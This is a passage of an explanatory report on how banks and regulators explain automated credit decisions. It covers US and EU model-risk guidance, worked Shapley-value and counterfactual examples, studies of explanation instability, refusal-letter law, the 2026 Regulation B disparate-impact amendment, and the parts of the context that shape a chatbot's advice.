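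The guidance is not enforceable, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which can take actions such as making payments. At a large American bank, it would cover a conventional credit-scoring model but not the loan assistant.

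The agencies planned to ask banks and others about these newer systems. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, promised a formal request for information "in the near future" in *Model Risk Management* (2026), its April notice about the new guidance. The request was still only planned in June, when The Daily Record (2026) reported that regulators were already questioning banks privately about their use of AI. No published version had been found by early December.

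In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, which the agency now calls "super intelligence" in line with a presidential order. The framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure rather than to technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may therefore deserve more scrutiny than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank could consider several factors when it classifies a use, including explainability, reversibility and the effect on customers. The law firm adds that the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

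American regulators also face pressure from both directions. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants a lighter touch for low-risk uses (Campbell, *Bowman*, 2026). Federal agencies spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance, and state attorneys general want Congress to move the opposite way (Pape, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, 2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, now have their own questions, document requests and risk tiers for AI (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

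### Whether proportionality rewards opacity

A firm could exploit this flexibility by buying a model that nobody can explain, then arguing that any demand for an explanation is disproportionate because meeting it would be impossible or ruinously expensive. A competitor with a simple scorecard could not make that argument and would face the full duty to explain.

Some existing rules require less when less is known about a model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that Japan's financial regulator accepts that a bank may have to validate another firm's model on the best information available. A bank that buys a closed model may therefore need less evidence than one that builds its own. SR 26-2 has a similar effect, because replacing a conventional model with a generative one takes the model outside the guidance's scope. Canada's questionnaire has a smaller flaw of the same kind. A department that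 does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, which makes the system look safer when the question is about risk.

Firms can also bargain over the exception that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose. *Explainability of an AI system*, a commentary from CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, supports their broad approach because strict rules would in effect prohibit the most advanced models. But it warns that the condition of a limited gap in explainability is uncertain. Without a definition, each firm can argue that its own gap is small.

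Proportionality can also support the opposite result. Necessity requires the least restrictive measure that still achieves the aim. If a lender can neither explain its refusals nor protect applicants in some other way, no measure milder than a ban would achieve the aim, so the authority can justify barring the system from that use. The model's complexity then counts against the lender. The standards of the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe them, go further and say that a firm must not consider another company's model fit for purpose if it does not fully understand the model.

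That rule gives firms a strong reason to demand information from their suppliers, but it applies regardless of the stakes. Few people could claim to understand a large language model fully, so a strict reading would keep a bank from using one even to edit internal memos. A proportionate ban would depend on the use as well as the model.

Much also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest requiring developers to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler models in a variety of scenarios. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 of every 1,000 loans approved by a simple model end in default. If the complex model cuts that to 29, the lender has almost no benefit to weigh against the loss of explainability. If it cuts the figure to 18, the benefit is worth considering, although applicants still need reasons. The paper also cites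 a Canadian report that questions whether complex models always predict better, so the regulator should not assume a benefit.

The firm should likewise have to show that it did not cause the difficulty itself. A provider that deleted its old prompts cannot reasonably cite the burden of reconstructing them as a reason to withhold an explanation, because firms could then avoid the duty by keeping poor records.

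Some risk-rating systems already count opacity against a model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that existing guidelines make explainability matter most for the models that lack it, because a complex model in a sensitive use is likely to be rated high-risk and so scrutinized more closely. The effect is weak in Canada's questionnaire, where the system's ability to explain its results is only one of the topics in a group of questions worth 15 of the 169 points. Even the worst answers to the whole group would add less than 9 percentage points.

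A ban can also be narrow. If the provider cannot explain why the bank's assistant discourages self-employed customers, and no prompt or filter reliably stops it, the authority could ban the assistant from advising anyone on whether to apply. The assistant could still tell the translator which documents she needs and where to send them.

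## Explaining a decision by its inputs

Suppose the translator applies for the loan after all and the bank refuses her. A credit-scoring model with a fixed list of input variables makes this decision, and the assistant plays no part in it. To find out what led to the refusal, the bank can change some of those variables, run the model again and see how the score changes. The bank does not need to look inside the model, so this works even with one it bought from another firm.

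An invented model with three variables is small enough to work through by hand:

score = 660 − 50 × missed payments − 80 × P

P is 1 if the applicant uses more than 60% of her credit card limit and has less than five years of credit history, and 0 otherwise. The bank approves anyone who scores at least 600. The translator has one missed payment, uses 90% of her limit and has two years of history, so she scores 660 − 50 − 80 = 530. The bank compares her with a reference applicant who has no missed payments, uses 30% of the limit and has eight years of history. That applicant scores 660, so an explanation has to account for a gap of 130 points.

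### Dividing up the lost points

The missed payment cost 50 points. Card use and short history cost 80, but only in combination, so it is unclear how much of the loss belongs to each. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for games in which players cooperate, gives one answer. It considers every order in which the variables could switch from the reference applicant's values to the translator's, and credits each variable with its average effect:

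φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of variable i, and d is the number of variables. S is any group of the other variables, including the empty group, and |S| is its size. The term v(S) is the number of points lost when the variables in S have the translator's values and the rest have the reference applicant's. The second bracket is the extra loss when i joins the group. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the proportion of all orders in which exactly the variables in S switch before i. (The sign "!" means multiplying a number by every whole number below it, down to 1, and 0! is 1.) With three variables, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty or has two members, and 1/6 when it has one.

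The bank needs eight scores from the model:

| Variables with the translator's values | Score | Points lost, v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 660 | 0 |
| Missed payment | 610 | 50 |
| Card use | 660 | 0 |
| History | 660 | 0 |
| Missed payment, card use | 610 | 50 |
| Missed payment, history | 610 | 50 |
| Card use, history | 580 | 80 |
| All three | 530 | 130 |

For card use, the sum is:

φ = 1/3 × (0 − 0) + 1/6 × (50 − 50) + 1/6 × (80 − 0) + 1/3 × (130 − 50) = 40

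History also gets 40 points and the missed payment gets 50, bringing the total to 130. If the bank gives the translator one main reason, it will be the missed payment.

Real models have too many variables for Shapley values to be calculated exactly. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, note that the exact calculation for a model with d variables needs 2^(d−1) groups for each variable, which is 524,288 when there are 20 variables. Most people use SHAP, which estimates the values from a sample of these groups. It usually fills in the missing values from a background sample of people rather than from a single reference applicant.

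### Finding the smallest change that reverses the decision

A counterfactual explanation starts from the result the applicant wanted. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, compute it by searching for an imaginary applicant x′ who is as similar as possible to the real applicant x but gets the desired result y′:

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + dist(x, x′)

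For the translator, f(x′) is the model's decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and y′ is 1. The first term penalises a failure to reach approval, and the computer raises its weight λ until the search succeeds. The second term penalises large changes. A year of history and a percentage point of card use are not comparable, so the distance divides each change by how much that variable typically varies:

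dist(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, the typical gap between a person's value for variable k and the middle value. Suppose it is 25 percentage points for card use and two years for history. The translator would score 610 if she used 60% of her limit, a distance of 30 ÷ 25 = 1.2. She would also score 610 with five years of history, a distance of 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. Removing the missed payment would only raise her score to 580. The closest counterfactual is therefore that the bank would have approved her if she had used 60% of her card limit instead of 90%.

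The missed payment has the largest Shapley value, but the counterfactual explanation leaves it out. Both calculations are correct. The Shapley values split the 80-point penalty between two variables, so each looks less important than the missed payment, even though changing either one would remove the whole penalty.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) find this problem in a procedure proposed by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo. The procedure chooses the reasons for the refusal notices that lenders must send by naming the factors with the largest Shapley values. If a credit agency had misreported an applicant's card use, the notice might give her no reason to check that record. But judging each factor by the effect of changing it alone would miss any penalty that either of two factors could trigger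 by itself.

A counterfactual explanation suits an applicant who wants a loan next month, but a supervisor who wants to know what the model relies on should not depend on one, because it describes only some of the inputs that affect the decision. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

### The comparison behind the numbers

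The bank could have chosen a different reference applicant who also scores 660, with no missed payments and low card use but only two years of history. Both applicants would then have the same length of history, so its share would drop to zero, card use would account for the full 80 points and the missed payment would still account for 50. Card use would become the main reason, although neither the translator nor the model had changed.

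The shares still add up to 130. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that such a match does not show that the reference was appropriate. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the cut-off, because the applicant wants to know where she fell short of approval. The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure allows this, but they illustrated it with a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every variable.

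A background sample avoids having to pick one person, but someone still has to decide how to fill in the missing values. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common options: draw them at random, draw values that fit the known ones, or follow the causal links between variables. Random draws can create people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of credit history, and the model's score for such a person may mean little.

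Correlated variables can also hide a cause. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained several models on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. An earlier default was among the strongest predictors in the simplest model. In the most complex model, it ranked 16th of 17 by SHAP, because that model relied on the lender's loan grade, which already reflected the default. A refusal letter based on this ranking would describe the model correctly but would not mention the default behind the bad grade.

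### How often explanations disagree

The newest measurements suggest that minor technical choices greatly affect explanations. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (November 2026) reports the effect of grouping people's ages into ranges without retraining the model. Depending on the test, 45% to 94% of cases showed a large change in SHAP's score for age while the predicted class stayed the same. LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to a model's behaviour around one case, changed less in relative terms but gave less consistent results between runs.

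In August, Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP and LIME on their loan data. The methods' top-ten lists had eight variables in common but ranked them differently, and LIME's top variable ranked eleventh in SHAP. Some disagreement is expected because different methods often calculate different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore advises analysts to check that two methods explain the same output with the same comparison before drawing conclusions. It also cites a study of six methods by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median correlation between rankings was below 0.5 (1 means identical order).

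SHAP can also give different explanations of the same decision when it is run more than once. Hwang and colleagues ran it five times on the same model and the same people, with a new background sample of 100 each time. On one credit dataset, with one type of neural network, the top-ranked variable differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. On a smaller credit dataset, the variable that usually ranked first did so about 96% of the time. A bank should therefore repeat its own explanations to check that they are stable before it sends anyone a "main reason". If it is allowed to choose among the runs, it can pick the most convenient reason.

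Turning the scores into sentences can introduce further errors. Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model the scores for one case that looked like a refusal, a request for a loan as large as the applicant's annual income, and asked it to write the rationale. The rationale listed age, income and business purpose as counting against the applicant, although the scores showed that all three lowered the risk. It omitted the size of the loan, by far the largest factor. One case is too few to estimate an error rate, but a bank could catch this kind of mistake automatically by comparing the text with the scores.

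### Reasons an applicant cannot use

In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) tested whether the usual lists of reasons would help people get approved. One of their models was a logistic regression trained on home-equity lending data. Of the people it refused, 41.0% could have reversed the decision by changing one variable, 36.8% could have done so only by changing several together, and 22.2% could not have reversed it. When the researchers listed each person's top four variables by SHAP score, 77.3% of the lists contained no variable that could reverse the decision on its own. With LIME, the figure was 92.7%.

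A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would alter the decision, but the person may be unable to make it. If the length of credit history varied more between people, with a median absolute deviation of four years, the translator's closest counterfactual would be three more years of credit history. That explanation would be accurate, but it wouldn't help her this month. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest offering several different counterfactuals.

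Some counterfactuals would be strange advice even if the applicant could follow them. Cheon and colleagues found that a model would approve one person, who was using 99% of their available credit, if that figure fell to 66% but not if it fell to 55%. The model would approve another person only if their monthly income fell. Such results are more useful to a supervisor than to an applicant because they reveal a flaw in the model.

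Cheon and colleagues propose ranking variables by the proportion of possible changes that would lead to approval. If the translator can move her card use to any other multiple of 10% between 0% and 100%, seven of the ten options (those at or below 60%) would get her approved, so card use scores 0.7. Her missed payment scores 0 because changing it alone would not get her this loan. She should still hear about it so that she can have the record corrected if the payment was in fact on time.

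### Replacing the model instead of explaining it

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that lenders, courts and hospitals should use models that people can interpret directly. Rudin says that explaining black-box models afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could do great harm. The measurements above support part of this case. An explanation from a separate method can be wrong about the model, a risk the translator's three-variable formula avoids because it is the model. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further, casting doubt on whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box.

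The usual objection to simple models is that they predict less well. Researchers often measure this with the AUC, the chance that a model rates a random borrower who defaults as riskier than a random one who repays. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Pratama and Tseng's logistic regression reached 0.866 and their most complex model 0.954. Out of 6,517 applications, at the cut-offs they chose, the logistic regression would have refused 570 good applicants and the complex model 40. Applicants therefore have a stake in accuracy as well as in explanations.

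Explainable boosting machines, like logistic regression, are interpretable. An explainable boosting machine learns a separate curve for each variable and adds up the results, so anyone can read off exactly what each variable contributed. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) and *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) both describe its accuracy as comparable to XGBoost's, a popular opaque method.

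Hybrid models, which combine an interpretable part with an opaque one, solve less of the problem than they seem to. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, added an opaque correction to a logistic regression. On Taiwanese credit data, this raised the AUC by 0.057, to 0.776, about the same as XGBoost alone. But by their own measure, the interpretable part supplied at least 90% of the result in only 6.3% of cases.

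The loss of accuracy depends on the data and on which interpretable model a lender tries. A lender that has to justify an opaque model by its accuracy should therefore compare it with a good interpretable model, not just the simplest one. A lender that adopts the interpretable model will still have to choose which reasons to give, because the two methods named different factors even though the translator's formula is completely visible.

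### What people do with more detail

Seeing the whole rule does not necessarily help people judge a decision. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested this for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) with 8,860 adults. They built a simple algorithm from real credit files to predict missed payments, then used it to create five credit card applications. Participants imagined being each applicant, read a profile they were to treat as true, and saw the decision with an explanation. They accepted or challenged the decision and earned money for correct answers.

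The algorithm had correctly accepted one applicant and correctly refused another. It had wrongly refused the other three. In one case, its data included a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. In another, it used only debt collections and left out favourable facts such as an income of £180,000. In the last, it used several variables but not the applicant's income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four kinds of explanation:

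- The data overview listed all the information available to the algorithm, whether or not it used it, with the source and the average for past applicants.
- The list of factors covered only the variables that the algorithm used, with their importance and whether they helped or hurt.
- The combined version added sources and averages to the list of factors.
- The version with the rule also stated the exact condition for accepting or refusing the applicant.

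The table shows the results for the data overview, and how many percentage points higher or lower the other groups were.

| Outcome | Data overview | List of factors | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Reliance on one variable | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
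| Relevant variable ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt they had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who learned more about the algorithm's workings were more confident but, on average, made worse judgements. Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of the rule. The rule lowered correct judgements by 2 points when the data was wrong, 12 when the algorithm relied on one variable and 5 when it ignored a relevant one.

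The overall figures are averages of the five cases, so they depend on the mix that the researchers chose. For the list of factors, the average is (1 + 1 + 2 − 6 − 11) ÷ 5, or about −3. If wrong data were the only kind of error, the list's average would have been slightly positive. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) shows a similar difference between types of error among people who rightly challenged a decision. When the data was wrong, 69% of those with the data overview identified the error, compared with 78% to 80% in the other groups. When the algorithm had ignored income, 61% of those with the data overview identified the error, compared with 41% to 45% in the other groups.

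Belton and colleagues offer two possible reasons. A wrong entry may be easier to spot in a shorter list, and a stated rule may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed it instead of asking whether the rule makes sense. The contents of the lists may also have mattered. In the last case, the data overview included the applicant's income next to the average, while the other explanations left income out because the algorithm had not used it. Participants given those explanations could still see the applicant's income in the profile, but the explanations did not draw attention to it.

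The researchers call their reasons speculative because they did not design the experiment to test them. They also warn that the results may be specific to this setting, which involved one financial product, a few scenarios and a simplified algorithm that may not resemble how lenders decide. They presented every explanation as a table, although firms often use charts. Every group received some explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether the data overview was better than no explanation.

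Even with those limits, the results support giving different checks to different people. An applicant knows her own record and can catch a false entry if the lender shows it to her. Regulators should not count on her to notice bad logic, which a supervisor can look for across thousands of decisions.

### Why free text is harder

These methods need a list of variables, and the translator's message to the assistant does not come with one. If each word of a 40-word message counts as a variable, the exact Shapley calculation for each word uses 2³⁹ groups of the other words, or about 550 billion. Sampling reduces the work, but what counts as an "absent" word is unclear. Deleting "freelance" from "I work freelance" changes the claim, and replacing it with a random word may produce nonsense.

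Different words can also give the model the same information. Suppose the translator writes that she is "freelance" and, later, "self-employed". Deleting either word might change nothing because the other remains, yet either alone might be enough to trigger the bad advice. Shanklin and colleagues show that, in such cases, two standard tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One test deletes the words that the explanation names and checks whether the model's score falls, while the other keeps only those words and checks whether the score stays high.

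Counterfactuals have a related problem. Wachter and colleagues observe that image classifiers can change their answer after barely visible changes to the image, and say that more research is needed before counterfactuals are reliable for such complex data. In text, the smallest change that reverses the advice might be a typing error, and the translator would learn nothing from it about why she got that advice.

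The assistant's reply is also text, so there is no score to divide among the inputs. The bank has to compare messages that differ in one phrase and count how often the assistant advises against applying. If the bank varies only the customer's words and never its own instructions to the assistant, it will find that employment status matters but miss the instruction that makes it matter.

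## What credit law requires lenders to explain

Credit law requires a lender that refuses an applicant to say which facts about the applicant affected the decision. The lender does not have to explain the model's training data or internal components. American and European rules differ in how much the lender must say about how those facts affected the decision.

### The refusal letter in American law

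The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a US law from the 1970s, bans discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, sex, age and national origin. It also gives people a right to know why a lender refused them credit. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires lenders to state the principal reasons and to be specific. A lender cannot simply cite its internal policy or say that the applicant's score was too low.

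The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the regulation, also publishes an official commentary on it. *Comment for 1002.9* gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The reasons it gives must be factors it actually considered or scored, and it may not leave out a principal one. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. A lender must name a factor such as the age of a car even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. It need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it can cite "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

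If the translator's bank were American, its letter could therefore consist of just the phrases "payment record", "use of credit card limit" and "length of credit history". These would be accurate, but she would not learn that the bank would have approved her if she had been using 60% of her card limit, or that her short credit history did no harm on its own.

CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) gives two purposes for these letters, citing a Senate report and a 1983 court decision. The letters help prevent and expose discrimination, because the lender has to commit to a reason. They also help applicants improve their credit and correct a lender's mistakes. The three phrases work well for correcting mistakes, since someone who has always paid on time will query "payment record". They are less useful to someone who wants to qualify next year and needs to know how much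 has to change.

The commentary accepts two ways of picking the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. It may use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either one. Suppose the bank used an old-fashioned scorecard that awards separate points for each factor, with these invented figures:

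| Factor | Translator's points | Average of those who just passed | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 120 | 140 | 20 | 190 | 70 |
| Card use | 60 | 105 | 45 | 115 | 55 |
| Length of history | 40 | 70 | 30 | 80 | 40 |

Card use ranks first in one comparison and the payment record ranks first in the other. The translator would hear about all three factors either way, but if there were twenty factors and room for only four reasons, the choice of comparison could determine whether she hears about her card use.

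Both comparisons work only if every factor has its own points. The model that refused the translator has no separate points for card use and length of history, because it penalises them only in combination. The bank would first have to divide the penalty between the two factors, for example with Shapley values, and the commentary gives no guidance on how to do that.

This problem is much bigger in real models. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) reported examiners' findings on credit scoring. Some car lenders used models with more than a thousand input variables, according to a summary in Hudson Cook's *CFS Bites of the Month 2025 Annual Review*. The examiners also found that car lenders had not checked whether their procedures for selecting reasons produced accurate ones. A letter with four reasons drawn from a thousand variables can look normal even when the lender has selected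 the wrong ones, and the applicant cannot tell.

### How specific a reason has to be

The bureau tried to settle how these rules apply to complex models in two circulars, which it has since withdrawn. Circular 2022-03, from May 2022, said that a complex algorithm did not excuse a lender from giving reasons. Circular 2023-03, from September 2023, said that a lender using the checklist of common reasons in the bureau's sample letter could not tick the closest one if the real reason was missing from the list.

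The CFPB warned that if a model rejects applicants because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason to give them, even if the lender believed that profession mattered because it affected future income. An applicant who reads that reason may send in better payslips, which would change nothing if the model scores her job title.

The circular's other main example was a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops. Giving "purchasing history" as the reason would probably be too vague, and the lender would have to give details such as the type of shop or goods. The Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2008 that the card company CompuCredit did something similar to customers of businesses such as pawn shops and night clubs.

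Causal proportionality leads to the same answer in this example. "Purchasing history" is too broad, as "coloured" was for the pigeon, because most purchases would have made no difference. The date and price of one visit to a pawn shop would be too specific if any other visit would have had the same effect. A customer who is given "purchases at pawn shops" as the reason learns what mattered.

Some lawyers thought the bureau was raising the standard. The law firm Skadden pointed out in *CFPB Applies Adverse Action Notification Requirement* (2024) that no reason on the sample forms is as specific as the location of a business. A typical reason is an unsatisfactory record of paying on time.

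The bureau withdrew both circulars and dozens of other documents on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page. It explained in the Federal Register (2025) that it now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on firms. It also saw less need for guidance because it planned to do less enforcement. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

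The circulars were never binding, and the duty to give specific, accurate reasons does not depend on them. The profession example follows almost directly from the commentary, which requires lenders to name the factors they actually scored. The shopping example has weaker support, because a lender could now argue that "purchasing history" accurately names its factor, and the bureau no longer has a published view to the contrary.

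### What a European lender must add

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) imposes a similar duty by entitling people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in Case C-203/22, the dispute over the Austrian customer's phone contract. An Austrian court had already found that the firm behind the credit check, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, broke the GDPR by neither supplying the information nor giving sufficient reasons why it could not. The court that had to enforce this decision asked the Court of Justice what the firm must do in practice.

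The Court answered that the firm must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied". Under that standard, the translator would receive more than three phrases. The bank might tell her that it deducted points for one missed payment and applied a further penalty because she had both heavy card use and a short credit history.

The words "actually applied" matter for complex models. A general leaflet about credit scoring, however clear, would not meet the standard. SHAP scores are a harder case because they can change between runs, so a bank that relied on a single run might struggle to show that its account matched the procedure the model followed.

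The translator could read her bank's short formula, but the Court's refusal to accept an algorithm alone makes sense for larger models. A model that adds up several hundred decision trees would fill thousands of lines, and a step-by-step description would be no easier to use.

Instead, the Court suggested that the firm could tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A bank can check this kind of counterfactual explanation directly by changing the data and running the model again. But the Court said only that such an explanation could be appropriate, and it would not always be enough by itself. The translator's closest counterfactual, for example, leaves out her missed payment.

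A firm that claims trade secrets must let the supervisory authority or court balance them against the customer's rights in each case. The Court added that member states may not adopt a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake. American lenders face less of this conflict because a letter that only names factors reveals little about how the lender weighs them.

### What an applicant can do with the answer

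In both the American and European systems, the level of detail depends on what an applicant can do with it. To correct a false entry, change her finances or dispute the decision, she needs to know which facts about her mattered. The American advice against giving more than four reasons and the European requirement for a concise explanation both limit detail she cannot use. The right to an explanation applies even when the stakes are small, as in the case of the Austrian customer who wanted only a cheap phone contract.

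American law requires a reason to be accurate, but the reason need not be something the applicant can change. Many of the lists that Cheon and colleagues tested contained no variable that could reverse the decision on its own, yet they might still satisfy Regulation B. A European counterfactual comes closer to practical advice, although it too can involve a change that the applicant cannot make.

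Both systems also rely on applicants to notice when something is wrong, but applicants cannot see anyone else's case. The FCA's experiment also suggests that they are much more likely to catch false data than a bad rule.

### Patterns that no refusal letter shows

Suppose a bank's model penalises short credit histories, which are common in one immigrant community. The bank's analysts build a second version that uses rent payments instead, and test both on the same applicants.

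| Version of the model | Refusals per 1,000 applicants from the community | Refusals per 1,000 other applicants | Defaults per 1,000 loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses length of credit history | 320 | 200 | 30 |
| Uses rent payments instead | 230 | 195 | 30 |

Even if the bank sent an accurate letter to everyone it refused, none of them would learn from it that the model refuses 120 more people per 1,000 from the community than from elsewhere, or that the second version would cut the gap to 35 without increasing defaults. To find that out, someone has to compare the results for many applicants and test another model.

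Until 2026, Regulation B gave regulators a clear reason to do this, because it recognised disparate impact, the harm that a neutral-looking practice does to a protected group. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, quotes the old commentary. It said that such a practice could be illegal even if the lender did not intend to discriminate, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less unequal means. The bank in the example would have had trouble defending its first version, because the second was just as good at avoiding defaults.

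The bureau had expected lenders to look for these patterns. Its January 2025 report emphasized testing models for both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025). The law firm Orrick (2026) reports, from the bureau's own account, that under new leadership the bureau then closed all open examinations and investigations that relied on disparate impact and ended related enforcement orders.

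In April 2026 the bureau wrote the change into Regulation B, effective 21 July. The amended regulation states that ECOA does not provide for the "effects test", another name for disparate impact. A neutral factor that stands in for a protected characteristic can still be illegal, but only if someone designed or applied it intending to help or harm people because of that characteristic. The amendment did not change the duty to give reasons for a refusal.

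Under the old rule, the table would have been most of the examiner's case. The new rule also requires the examiner to find out why the bank chose to use length of credit history, which means reading emails, minutes and records of the versions it rejected. Tests of the whole model cannot establish anyone's intention, but they still help, because a factor that does not track membership of the community can hardly serve as a substitute for it.

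The new rule may also reward a bank for never comparing the two versions, since nobody can then accuse it of keeping the first one because of the gap. A bank that runs the comparison and still keeps the first version has created evidence against itself.

### The dispute over the amendment

Two lawsuits challenge the amendment. The National Fair Housing Alliance and other plaintiffs filed the first in Washington, D.C. on 27 May 2026. They include two fair-lending compliance companies, BLDS and SolasAI, which could lose business if lenders test their models less, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. The plaintiffs argue that the amendment conflicts with ECOA and that the bureau did not follow the proper procedure or respond adequately to public comments. They did not ask the court to suspend the amendment while it considers the case. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts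 association of community development organisations filed the second lawsuit in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to a press release from the NCLC, which helps represent the plaintiffs (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

The main legal question is what Congress meant by discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and the other grounds. The bureau argues that matching the regulation to the act's wording matters more than people's reliance on the old interpretation. The NCLC replies that Congress modelled the act on employment law, where the Supreme Court had already accepted disparate impact, and that regulators and courts had read the act to cover disparate impact for about 50 years. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. It held that anti-discrimination laws cover such claims when their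 text refers to the consequences of actions as well as to intentions, and when allowing the claims fits the laws' purpose. The courts now have to decide whether ECOA is such a law, and they do not have to accept the bureau's reading.

Even if the amendment survives, some regulators will still need to explain how a model treats whole groups. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other loans secured on a home. State law may allow disparate impact claims over credit cards, car loans and personal loans. The NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a credit decision with a disparate impact may be illegal there. A national lender may therefore have to run much the same tests as before, though for different authorities.

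Regulators also need to look at the whole model to check that refusal letters are accurate. An examiner who reads one letter cannot tell whether a bank's method regularly leaves out an important factor. To find out, the examiner could take a thousand refused applications, change the factors each letter names, and see how often the model's decision changes. This test has nothing to do with disparate impact, so the amendment gives the bureau no reason to stop doing it.

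### Advice before an application

These rules would have helped the translator little when the assistant first told her not to apply. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender's answer to an enquiry counts as a refusal if the lender evaluates the person's information, decides not to approve the request and tells the person so. If the assistant had asked for her accounts and then told her the bank would not lend to her, the bank might owe her reasons. A general remark that self-employed people would do better not to apply probably does not count as a refusal.

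Regulation B separately prohibits lenders from discouraging applications on grounds such as race or sex, but employment status is not a protected ground. The prohibition could apply if the assistant gave the same advice to women and not to men. The 2026 amendment narrowed the prohibition to spoken, written or visual statements, which would still include a chatbot's replies. According to the NCLC, a regulator must now show that the lender knew, or should have known, that its statement would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms on a protected ground. Evidence about the bank's own instructions to the assistant would matter a great deal, because the bank could hardly claim to be unaware of a prompt it wrote.

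## Explaining behaviour by the system prompt

The bank's system prompt is only part of the text the model receives before each reply, and any part of that text could have caused the bad advice.

| Text | Who supplies it | What it might contain at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's instructions | The provider | "Never promise a customer a loan" |
| Deployer's system prompt | The bank | "Do not encourage applications that are likely to fail" |
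| Tool descriptions | The provider or the bank | How to look up today's interest rates |
| Memory | The system, from earlier conversations | "This customer is self-employed" |
| Retrieved documents | A search of the bank's website | A page of lending criteria |
| Tool results | Other software | Today's interest rates |
| Conversation | The customer and the assistant | "I work freelance" |

Tools are programs the model can use, such as a search engine or a calculator. Their descriptions can be much longer than the system prompt. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025), a comparison of two versions of Anthropic's programming assistant, counted 169 lines of system prompt in the newer version and 851 lines about tools. An investigator who asked only for the system prompt would have missed about five-sixths of these lines.

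### Removing one line at a time

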